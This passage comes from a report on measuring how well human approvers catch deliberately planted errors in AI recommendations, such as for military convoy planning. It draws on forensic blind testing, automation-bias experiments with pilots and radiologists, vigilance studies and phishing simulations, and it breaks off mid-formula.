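| Fingerprints | 141 | 4 (3%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DNA, phones and recordings | 30 | 0 |

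Analysts got a coffee-shop gift card for identifying a fake and paid one dollar for a wrong guess, so most who noticed something had a reason to report it. Some correct guesses were lucky. For example, one firearms examiner correctly suspected a case was fake because the gun "smelled familiar", but she had never examined that gun before.

The centre rated all 901 results satisfactory. Where an answer differed from the expected one, the people who prepared the sample had made the mistake. In one case they had contaminated cocaine with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both. These mistakes and the faulty urine specimens are a good reason to recheck a planted error before blaming an officer for not giving the expected answer.

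The fake cases exposed two weaknesses in procedure. In one case, an analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone, and the centre rewrote its instructions. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, which the second check was meant to catch. The centre added a third check, but it might have done better to ask why the second one failed, since each person may have relied on the other.

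A perfect record also depends on what counts as satisfactory. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, describe 51 fake firearms cases from 2015 to 2021. Examiners compared bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. They never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one. But in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer, or 43%, they called the evidence inconclusive. (The paper's figure of 40.3% also counts 29 items that were unsuitable for comparison.)

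| Truth | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (386) | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Different guns (143) | 26% | 74% | 0% |

The centre accepts "inconclusive" as a correct answer if the marks are too poor to support a firm conclusion, and it made many of the cases hard on purpose. But an examiner who called everything inconclusive would never make a recorded error. An officer could likewise avoid recorded errors by sending every doubtful recommendation back for more information. A tester should count such answers separately and ask whether a competent colleague could have decided on the same evidence.

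One part of the programme resembles approving an AI recommendation. Normally, a second firearms examiner can see the first one's conclusions while checking the work. In 40 cases the centre hid those conclusions, and the two examiners initially disagreed in eight. Disagreement seems to have been rarer when the second examiner could see the conclusions. Neuman and colleagues mention only one consultation over differing conclusions in the fake cases after a new policy on disputes began in 2018. The two sets of cases weren't matched, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that seeing an answer makes people less likely to reach a different one.

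### Making a planted case convincing

Most of the work in Houston goes into details unrelated to the analysis. The table shows what each case needs and what a headquarters might use instead.

| Need | Houston | Convoy recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A generated name and birth date, a Houston address and a case number from the police records system | A real unit and a convoy number from the normal series |
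| Paperwork | Police forms, packaging and barcodes | A supply request in the unit's usual format |
| Someone to answer questions | A police officer who has agreed to lend their name | An officer in the unit who can confirm the request |
| Key holder | A quality division that reports to senior management | An evaluation team outside the planning cell |
| Removal | Barriers that keep fake evidence out of national databases | A block between approval and the order |

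Analysts noticed even small departures from routine. They recognised some early planted cases because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began to write messily or with the wrong hand. They also noticed when several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived in the same batch, and when a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. Two analysts who sat near each other received portions of the same drug and saw that their results were almost identical. To make the cases more realistic, the police supplied some of the drugs, phones and guns they had awaiting destruction.

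Quality staff tell the officer named on a fake request about the test, because an analyst may phone that officer. An officer who hadn't been warned would truthfully deny sending the request, which would reveal the test. A headquarters that plants errors would also need to warn the base, because an officer who doubts a convoy's fuel figure may well call there.

The key holder must be able to identify each item afterwards without leaving a mark the examiner can see. When bullets come from more than one gun, Houston's staff mark them with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. The firearms researchers still had to discard 12 comparisons because someone had forgotten to mark the bullets or the ink had rubbed off. This is easier in software, where a hidden identifier doesn't rub off, but the log that officers see must not reveal it. One fingerprint examiner recognised a fake because the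 custody record showed that the quality division had handled the item.

Removing the fake result can take as much planning as inserting the case. Some of Houston's staff have their fingerprints in the local police database under false names. To keep these prints out of state and national searches, the centre uses them only in invented burglaries and other non-violent crimes, where its rules call for a local search. Fake bullets and cartridge cases do not go into the national ballistics network. DNA analysts compare unknown profiles with a list that includes staff and purchased samples, which keeps fake profiles out of the national database. A planted convoy could leave similar traces in a fuel forecast or a vehicle schedule, even if nobody sent the order.

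The materials are cheap for most sections, though blood samples cost about $29,000 in 2018. Labour is the larger burden, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. The planning cell that plants eight errors a week would produce about half as many cases as Houston, so it might need one person if each case took similar work.

### Wrong AI outputs in hospitals

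Researchers have given doctors incorrect AI suggestions in experiments, but as of 2026 no hospital seems to have published results from planting incorrect AI outputs in live clinical work.

The hidden-mammogram study came close to planting errors in AI recommendations. Its images carried marks from computer-aided detection, software that highlights suspicious areas, but the researchers didn't alter the marks. A hospital could insert a mammogram with a known cancer and delete its mark, or add a mark to an image of a healthy breast. Because the patient wouldn't exist, a wrong reading couldn't delay anyone's treatment, although reading the image would take time from real patients. Evans and colleagues suggest that their method could become a routine quality check.

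Inventing a patient works in screening because the radiologist sees only images and records. A doctor at a bedside sees the patient in person, so a planted error there would have to concern a real patient. Military recommendations vary in the same way. An invented supply request for next week may exist only on a screen, but a recommendation to move a patrol already in the field concerns real soldiers, and the officer may be talking to them on the radio.

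## What catch rates to expect when AI advice is wrong

Duolingo's exam proctors seem to be the only people with a published catch rate for planted AI errors in real work. An auditor judging a headquarters' score therefore has to rely mainly on experiments in which researchers deliberately give people wrong advice. Catch rates in these experiments range from almost zero to about 90%.

### False warnings and wrong instructions

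Automation researchers first collected such figures in aviation. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator. During the flight, the alert system falsely announced an engine fire, according to Aviation Today (2000). The pilots had heard beforehand that they could check five other signs of a fire, but virtually all shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

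The researchers also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. The result comes from a single warning about a danger that seems to demand quick action, so it doesn't show that pilots obey every false message. Skitka's students, who had nothing at stake, resisted about a third of the wrong instructions they received.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) asked 18 people to match weapons to targets in a simulated command post using imperfect aids. When the aid was usually right, its mistakes hurt performance more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. When it was wrong more often, both kinds of aid hurt performance. An officer who receives a finished convoy plan may therefore catch fewer errors than one who receives a table of routes, bridges and fuel figures.

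### Wrong suggestions to doctors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The results in the second and third columns below come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

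| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Estimated share of advice copied | Estimated accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

Nobody read the mammograms without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted. The second column is no substitute for an unaided baseline, because the right suggestions helped the radiologists too. But a simple model gives a rough idea of what they would have done alone. Suppose a radiologist copies the suggestion in a share *a* of cases and otherwise judges alone, with accuracy *u*. Then

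accuracy with right advice = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − *a*) × *u*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *a*, and either line then gives *u*. By this estimate, the experienced radiologists copied less and were also better on their own. The estimate depends on right and wrong suggestions being equally tempting and their mammograms being equally hard, which may not be true.

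Accuracy is also a stricter measure than catch rate, because a radiologist who rejected the AI's wrong rating but chose a different wrong one counted as incorrect. Radiologists may therefore have rejected more than 19.8% of the wrong suggestions. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than real systems make, and that no patient depended on the answers.

Experience mattered even more in an experiment with 20 radiology residents. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave them 15 written cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. ChatGPT drafted the cases and two radiologists checked them. About half of the estimates each resident saw were misleading, by 33 to 80 percentage points. For each case, the study compared residents who saw a misleading estimate with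 those who saw an accurate one, so the two conditions were equally hard.

The residents had to choose between annual screening, early follow-up, more imaging and a biopsy. The ten junior residents chose correctly in 77.3% of cases with an accurate estimate and 45.3% of cases with a misleading one. When the case described a cancer and the AI put the risk too low, they chose correctly 48% of the time, down from 92%. The ten senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly in 90.7% of cases with an accurate estimate and 89.3% with a misleading one. Under the model above, the juniors copied about 32% of the estimates and the seniors about 1%.

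Senior people may also be vulnerable to wrong AI advice. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study still lost 37 percentage points of accuracy. These radiologists had to interpret images, while the residents read written findings. They also saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, whereas the residents saw misleading estimates in random order from the start. With ten residents in each group, a few unusual people could have changed the residents' result.

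In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six cases and could consult a language model when they wished. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the model's suggestions in three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions, even though all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

A high catch rate can partly reflect a habit of ignoring the AI. In another trial in the same review, 50 physicians worked on complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently passed over much useful advice.

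### Problems that the software fails to flag

Skitka's students missed far more of the unannounced events with an aid than without one. In a further experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with one of each pair flying while the other watched the same display and did multiplication problems. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, a catch rate of 69%, whether or not they had a partner. Telling students that they could check the aid, telling them that they must, or explaining automation bias to them made no difference to these misses. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages didn't help either. A headquarters that adds a second approver can't assume that missed errors will fall accordingly.

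Sánchez describes a similar result among professionals. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 39% when using the AI and 71% without it. Eye tracking showed that incorrect prompts changed where readers looked, while correct ones did not.

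### Whether the AI label matters

People also follow bad advice from other people, so a low catch rate doesn't prove that the advice was followed because it came from an AI. To test how much the source matters, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and the other half that an AI system had. The exercise deserved either 8 or 2. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so any teacher could work out the fair grade.

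The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair grade. If every teacher had left the grade at 5, the average distance would have been 3 points.

| Fair grade | Average distance, grade from a colleague | Average distance, grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 is too harsh) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 (the 5 is too lenient) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the final grades were 0.3 points, or 22%, further from the correct grade. For the lenient grade, the label made no reliable difference. These averages can't be converted into catch rates, because an average distance of 1.5 points could mean that half of the teachers corrected the grade completely and half left it alone, or that everyone moved it halfway.

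Younger, better educated and more technically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI grade, although the differences between groups were uncertain. A headquarters may therefore be making a mistake if it picks its most enthusiastic AI users as approvers.

Officers, too, may be more lenient toward errors in one direction than in the other. An officer may approve a recommendation to send six tankers where four would do, if the extra two seem prudent, but reject a recommendation to send four where six are needed. The tester should plant errors of both kinds and count them separately.

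In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much when it supposedly came from a human expert as when it came from an AI. A headquarters can run this comparison by presenting some flawed recommendations as a staff officer's work. If approvers let those through just as often, they are deferring to colleagues too, and a campaign against automation bias will probably achieve little.

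### Easy errors and hard ones

The type of error can matter more than anything about the reviewer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed the same ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as the company's emissions in 2020, and participants judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in the same task. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

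| Error | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented number, such as one with two digits swapped | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules appeared on every screen, so participants who missed the third kind of error had the information they needed. But to catch it, they had to understand the rules and apply them to the table, whereas they could find a swapped digit just by comparing two numbers.

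Participants had even more trouble with one correct figure. To recognise it as correct, they had to know that there are two ways of counting the emissions from purchased electricity. 79% raised a false alarm by rejecting it. A tester who used this table alone to measure false alarms would have concluded that the reviewers rejected nearly everything.

### Effort, time and attitude

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half of the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the correct one. The participants with the extra work rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. In signal detection terms, the extra work raised their threshold for rejecting a figure but didn't make them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

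Many approval systems make it harder to reject a recommendation than to approve it. If an officer can approve a convoy with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the catch rate will understate how well the officer can spot errors. Shortening the form may then raise the catch rate more than retraining the officer.

Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small, but the pilots who had to account for their performance didn't improve either.

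The evidence that people catch more errors when they take longer is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect as on tasks where they didn't. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, slower participants were hardly more accurate in a direct comparison. When the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors, they found that slower participants caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Time limits probably matter more than the pace people choose. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

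Participants' attitudes to AI were the best predictor of their performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Those who were sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, despite raising more false alarms. Skitka similarly found that students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. Knowledge of AI may also matter. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn on national security decisions as evidence that both knowledge of AI and the difficulty of the task influence whether people distrust an algorithm or rely on it too much.

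A catch rate has to be measured by counting the errors reviewers catch. Asking whether they noticed any isn't enough, because someone who noticed one error out of ten would also answer yes. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned about AI errors later recalled seeing some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned, but these figures don't show how many errors each person caught.

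### The order of errors and the share of wrong advice

Beck and colleagues tested whether early experience with a system affects how much reviewers trust it by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong. This had no measurable effect on how reviewers handled the next seven. However, they cite earlier research in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more mistakes. Three examples may be too few to change anyone's mind. An officer who has approved thousands of good recommendations has a much longer history with the system, which an experiment with a few dozen items can't reproduce.

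The same manipulation gave one group four wrong figures in ten and the other seven in ten, yet their catch rates were similar. Errors were common in both groups, so this result doesn't show that the share of wrong advice is unimportant. Errors are much rarer in ordinary work, and because of the prevalence effect, most of the experimental catch rates may be higher than those to expect there. But real approvers know that lives may depend on their decisions, which could make them more careful than volunteers.

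### The catch rates side by side

The table lists the results that can be expressed as a catch rate or the share of correct decisions when the advice was wrong. It includes two studies from earlier sections, by Manzey and colleagues and by Belzak and colleagues.

| Study | Reviewers | Wrong advice | Caught or correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues | Airline pilots | 1 false fire warning | Almost none | None |
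| Skitka | 40 students | 6 wrong instructions | 35% | None |
| Skitka | 40 students | 6 missing alerts | 59% | 97% without the aid |
| Skitka, second experiment | 144 students | 6 missing alerts | 69% | The same alone and in pairs |
| Manzey and colleagues | 42 students | 1 wrong diagnosis | 57% | 93% without the aid |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 wrong ratings | 20%, 25% and 46%, by rising experience | 80%, 81% and 82% with right advice |
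| Screening study in Sánchez | 10 breast-screening readers | Cancers the AI left unmarked | 39% | 71% without the AI |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 10 junior residents | 7 or 8 misleading risk estimates | 45% | 77% with accurate estimates |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 10 senior residents | 7 or 8 misleading risk estimates | 89% | 91% with accurate estimates |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online participants | 4 wrong figures | 31% to 82%, by type of error | None |
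| Belzak and colleagues | Exam proctors | 170 fake alerts per round | 50%, then 71% | None |

Three of these studies also measured how well people did without the machine. Their catch rates range from 39% to 59%, but the drop from unaided to aided performance is similar, at 38, 36 and 32 percentage points. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks have little in common and the groups were small, but it gives an auditor a rough idea of how much wrong or missing advice can lower performance.

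The same loss can account for very different shares of the misses. Using the formula from the section on what a caught or missed error shows, the aid was responsible for at least 93% of the misses among Skitka's students and 83% among Manzey and colleagues'. Among the breast-screening readers, the figure was only about 52%, because they missed many of the cancers without AI too. (This last figure is approximate, since it comes from medians.)

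### Choosing a pass mark

An auditor could use the table to justify almost any pass mark. A cell that catches half its planted errors has done better than the radiologists who received wrong ratings and worse than the senior residents, but neither comparison is very informative about convoys.

A fixed pass mark also depends on which errors the tester happens to choose. Suppose Beck and colleagues' participants took a test of ten errors, eight with a misspelt or invented number and two that broke a rule. Their expected catch rate would be

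0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 31% ≈ 72%

With two errors of the first kind and eight of the second, the same people would catch about 41%. If the pass mark were 60%, they would fail this test and pass the other. A headquarters that wanted a better result could plant easier errors.

A fairer standard is how well comparable officers do on the same problems without the AI. Suppose these officers plan 90% of the convoys correctly, while the approvers stop only 55% of the flawed recommendations. That gap of 35 points is as large as those in the experiments, and a tester would have an 80% chance of detecting it with about 25 problems in each condition. If the approvers stopped 80%, the tester would need about 200 problems in each condition for the same chance of detecting the ten-point gap.

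Both groups need the same documents. If a planner normally has an hour to work out a route and an approver has five minutes to check one, the shorter time may also explain part of the gap. The tester can test this by giving a second group of approvers the full hour. If they catch nearly as many errors as the planners avoid, the approvers need more time or fewer recommendations rather than more training.

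If the unaided officers get only 40% of the problems right, approvers who catch 40% of the errors are doing as well as anyone could expect, but they still let most errors through. Whether the headquarters can accept that depends on how many errors the software makes and how much harm each one would do. With 400 recommendations a week, of which 1.4% are flawed, a catch rate of 40% lets through three or four errors a week, and a rate of 90% lets through about one every two weeks. Three late fuel deliveries a week may be tolerable, but three air strikes on the wrong buildings are not. The limit on errors that get through applies to the whole system, so it would be unfair to use it as a pass mark for one officer. The headquarters can also meet it by improving the software or by adding an automatic check of routes against bridge reports.

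The other useful comparison is with the same unit's earlier results. Suppose a unit has a long record of catching about 75% of planted errors. Evaluators could plant 20 errors each quarter and investigate whenever the unit catches ten or fewer. If the catch rate hasn't changed, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 70 quarters. If it has fallen to 40%, a drop as large as those in the experiments, the rule has an 87% chance of triggering an investigation in the first quarter. The rule is poor at detecting small changes, and a fall to 65% would trigger an investigation that quarter only about one time in eight.

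This works only if the errors are equally hard to catch each time. With several similar cells, the evaluators can prepare two sets of errors and give half of the cells set A in spring and set B in autumn, and the other half the reverse. If set B is harder, it lowers the first half's autumn scores and the second half's spring scores by about the same amount, so the effects roughly cancel in the average change across all cells. With only one cell, the evaluators have to rely on pilot tests to match the difficulty of the two sets.

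The evaluators should start a new series after a major software update or a change of most of the staff, because the old 75% was measured with a different combination of people and software. They should also plot the false-alarm rate beside the catch rate. If both fall, the officers have probably become more willing to approve, perhaps because they trust the software more or because rejecting now takes more work. If only the catch rate falls, the evaluators should first check what has changed in the evidence the officers see.

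## How reviewers adapt once they know errors are planted

A unit's past catch rates are a fair standard only if its officers keep working the same way. Most will eventually learn of the test, if only because they catch a planted error. Some may then check more carefully, which helps with real errors too. Others may learn to catch planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

### Artificial signals and visits from a superior

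The idea that planted items keep people alert comes from research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. In one experiment, 82 university students spent two hours monitoring for a signal that had a 2% probability. The researchers added artificial signals, which had an 8% probability and were either identical to the real ones or different from them. Students detected more real signals when the artificial ones were identical. The researchers concluded that close imitations of the real signal, and immediate feedback, can help people detect it. Feedback also affected the number of false alarms.

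*Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees. The trainees watched a ring of 20 red lamps that lit up in turn, and pressed a button whenever a lamp failed to light. In one experiment, some also had to respond to a separate light in the middle of the ring or to a loud tone. Over 135 minutes, they detected no more of the real failures than trainees without these extra signals, and if anything slightly fewer. Bergum and Lehr suggest that signals so unlike the real ones amounted to a second task. Planted errors that reviewers can recognise at a glance may likewise add work without making them more watchful.

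Visits from a superior worked much better. The researchers told 20 trainees that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would visit from time to time. Each trainee had about four visits. The visitor stayed until at least one signal had appeared and pointed out any that the trainee missed. These trainees missed about 36% as many signals as trainees left alone, and the colonel had no measurably greater effect than the sergeant. The visitor's presence probably mattered more than the feedback, because in another of the experiments a display that reported every hit and miss made no significant difference.

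Trainees who gained 20 cents for each signal they detected and lost 20 cents for each one they missed did better than unpaid trainees only for the first 20 minutes. In a later session without pay, they did worse than trainees who had never been paid. A headquarters that gives prizes for catching planted errors could likewise find that, once the prizes stop, its reviewers do worse than if it had never offered them.

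More recent evidence on feedback is also mixed. Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, had students watch two-digit numbers for half an hour and respond when the digits were equal or differed by one. The analysis included 119 students. Those who were shown their response time and whether they had been right were faster than those without feedback, but no more accurate. The task may have been too easy for accuracy to improve.

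Sonar operators have a job closer to an approver's, because days or weeks can pass without a target. In *Methods For Mitigating The Vigilance Decrement In An Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, a review for the Canadian military, Arrabito, Abel and Lam (2007) cite a 1994 study in which artificial signals that closely resembled real targets helped people detect more sonar targets, and detect them sooner. They caution that researchers have tried such methods in the laboratory but have not established whether they work in operations.

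A higher detection rate can also come from a lower threshold for reporting a signal. In one experiment on detecting sounds, people who received feedback became more willing to report a signal and raised more false alarms. Bergum and Lehr give only the share of signals that trainees detected, so some of the supervised trainees' advantage may have come from pressing the button more readily.

### Training that includes failures

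Planted errors might also work as training, by showing people that the machine can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students and a simulated space capsule. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and proposed a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of the ten faults for the other half.

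In the test that followed, the aid overlooked two of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

| Failure in the test | Warned only | Warned and trained with silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| First fault without an alarm | 80% missed it | 18% missed it |
| Second fault without an alarm | 22% missed it | 18% missed it |
| Wrong diagnosis | 74% followed it, with almost no difference between the groups | |

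The benefit did not extend to kinds of failure the students had not met in training. Those who had experienced silent failures looked at the gauges more often when there was no alarm, about 19 times a minute compared with 14, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who were given wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the gauges more closely when the aid was silent. Both experiments were small, but they agree with the finding that students who kept meeting one extra letter in a search task got better at finding that letter but no others. If the only planted errors officers meet are destroyed bridges, they may never learn to notice when the software has left out a warning.

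*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This fits the table, where experience reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it. Checking habits seem to matter more for wrong advice. Bahner and colleagues found that students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the earlier, correct diagnoses, while those who followed it had opened 49%.

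Among students who had only been warned, the share who missed a silent failure in the test fell from 80% on the first to 22% on the next, so experiencing one failure seems to have helped about as much as the special training. Finding out about a planted error can likewise make an officer check more carefully. To measure how officers check when nothing has recently gone wrong, a tester should therefore report the catch rate for officers' first planted errors separately. This requires many officers, since even if 75 of 100 catch their first one, the Wilson interval runs from 66% to 82%.

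### Simulated phishing

Companies have run the largest experiments on planted items in ordinary work, using simulated phishing emails. An employee who clicks a link in one of these emails usually lands on a page that explains the test and gives advice. This is called embedded training.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. Employees who received a training page after falling for a phishing email were more likely to fall for later ones than employees who didn't. The researchers suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the company's IT security would protect them. But employees also had a button for reporting suspicious emails, and enough of them kept using it throughout the study that the company could detect a new phishing campaign within minutes. They reported hundreds of real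 campaigns that nobody had seen before.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised experiment with 19,789 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. Each employee received a simulated phishing email every month for eight months. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error message. Across the ten emails used in the study, an average of about 14% of the control group and 12% of the training groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points.

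The benefit may have been small because few people used the training. Over half of visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed the material less than 24% of the time. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, but they may already have been more careful. Bahner and colleagues, by contrast, had students practise for an hour and told them what they had missed.

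The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, but one about a change in holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%. Passing an early test also predicted little about later ones. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

The organisation's compulsory annual course also showed no sign of a lasting effect. The odds of clicking were practically the same however long ago the employee had taken it (an odds ratio of 0.998 for every 30 days). Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did better on knowledge tests straight after training but lost the gain within one to five months.

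Neither experiment shows whether the simulated emails themselves made people more careful, because the control groups received them too. A company can measure clicks on simulated emails only by sending them, and it can likewise measure how often officers catch planted errors only by planting some. Finding out whether officers catch more real errors than they did before the planting began requires an independent check of ordinary approvals.

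Reminding reviewers to check may work as well as training them. According to Ho and colleagues, a later study by Lain and others, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that phishing training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for the next failure. The study also found that people fell for phishing more from inattention than from ignorance, and that forcing the most susceptible employees to take training didn't help. Similarly, an officer who already knows how to read a bridge report may need a reason to open it more than further training.

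### Ways of beating the test

Officers can adapt to planted errors in at least six ways that raise their scores, or seem harmless, without making real work safer.

| Adaptation | Sign | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising planted errors by their look | Officers can pick them out of a mixed set | Give the AI an outdated input and let it make the error | Someone must check every line of the result |
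| Learning the stock of errors | Officers catch more reused errors than new ones | Retire each error after one use | A cell that plants eight a week needs about 400 new ones a year |
| Warning colleagues | Officers who meet an error late catch it more often than those who meet it first | Give each officer different errors | Officers' scores are harder to compare |
| Checking only what tends to be planted | Officers open one document more and the others less | Vary the types of error | Fewer errors of each type, so less precise results |
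| Rejecting more of everything | Officers reject more sound recommendations | Plant sound recommendations and score those too | Twice as many items to prepare |
| Dismissing real errors as tests | Officers approve a recommendation after opening evidence against it | Require the same response to a suspected test as to a real error | Officers spend working time on tests they have recognised |

These signs can appear by chance or for innocent reasons, so the tester needs a reasonable amount of data. Suppose officers catch 18 of 20 reused errors but only 11 of 20 new ones that a pilot group found equally hard. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time, so the officers have probably learned to recognize the reused errors. If they had caught 14 of the new ones, the tester would need to collect more data.

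### Leaks and cheating

People who expect to look bad in a test have often found out about it in advance. In 2006 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that from August 2003 to May 2004, staff at San Francisco airport had followed covert testers on security cameras and warned the screeners. In April 2006 an official at the Transportation Security Administration's headquarters emailed airport security managers about covert tests in progress and described a tester whose photo ID showed a different woman.

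The US Department of Energy found similar problems among the guards at its nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In June 2003 the guards defeated all four mock attacks in an exercise, although a computer simulation had predicted that they would lose two. The department's inspector general reported in January 2004 that two of the guards had seen the simulations shortly beforehand, and called the results tainted and unreliable. Current and former guards also described cheating that went back to the 1980s. They said that managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and that some guards covered the sensors that recorded laser "hits" or removed the batteries.

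The guards were caught because their result was surprisingly good, and a headquarters can set up a comparable check. Suppose a pilot group who know there is a mistake to find catch 60% of the planted errors, but approvers who are not supposed to know about the errors catch 95%. Somebody may have told the approvers what to look for. The approvers may also be better officers, so the tester should repeat the comparison with new errors that only two or three people have seen.

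Cheating can become normal when a score affects careers. In January 2014 the US Air Force suspended 92 nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom base in Montana because they had cheated in a monthly exam on launch procedures or might have known about the cheating. Officers had texted one another the answers. The pass mark was 90%, and many could have passed honestly. But commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, so officers felt they needed 100%. Investigators discovered the cheating through an unrelated drug inquiry, not from the scores.

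Planted errors are harder to share than exam answers if each officer receives different ones at unpredictable times, but easy to share if the whole cell receives the same flawed convoy plan on the same morning. An officer who discovers that the software is using last week's bridge report ought to tell everyone at once, and a headquarters that forbids such warnings to protect its test would make real errors more dangerous. It is better to let officers warn each other freely and count only the first officer's response to each error.

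### Checking only what tends to be planted

Officers can raise their scores without cheating if they shift their attention, perhaps unknowingly, to wherever the tester usually puts errors.

Suppose every recommendation depends on a map, a fuel report and a repair schedule, and an officer has time to open two of the three. An officer who chooses at random opens each document two thirds of the time. Now suppose that 80% of the planted errors contradict the map, while 10% contradict each of the other documents. If the officer notices, and always opens the map plus one of the others, the expected catch rate on planted errors rises from 67% to

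0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × ½ = 90%

This assumes the officer finds every error in a document they open. If a third of the real errors contradict each document, the officer still catches only 67% of them. If only a fifth contradict the map, and the rest are split evenly between the other two documents, the officer catches 60%, fewer than before the test began. The score has risen by 23 points, but the headquarters is no safer in the first case and less safe in the second.

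Access logs would show officers narrowing their checks to the kinds of errors that are planted. Matching the planted errors to the mix of real ones removes most of the incentive to do this, but the real mix changes over time and is never fully known. The tester should therefore include some planted errors of types that have never appeared in the test. A sharp drop in the catch rate on those errors would show how narrow the officers' checking had become.

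### Rejecting more of everything

An officer who fears missing a planted error can reject anything that looks slightly odd. Signal detection theory gives an idea of how far this might go. Suppose a headquarters makes a miss *k* times as costly to the officer as it was before, for example by reporting every miss to the commander, and leaves the cost of a false alarm unchanged. An ideal officer would then lower the threshold for rejecting a recommendation by

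ln(*k*) / *d*′

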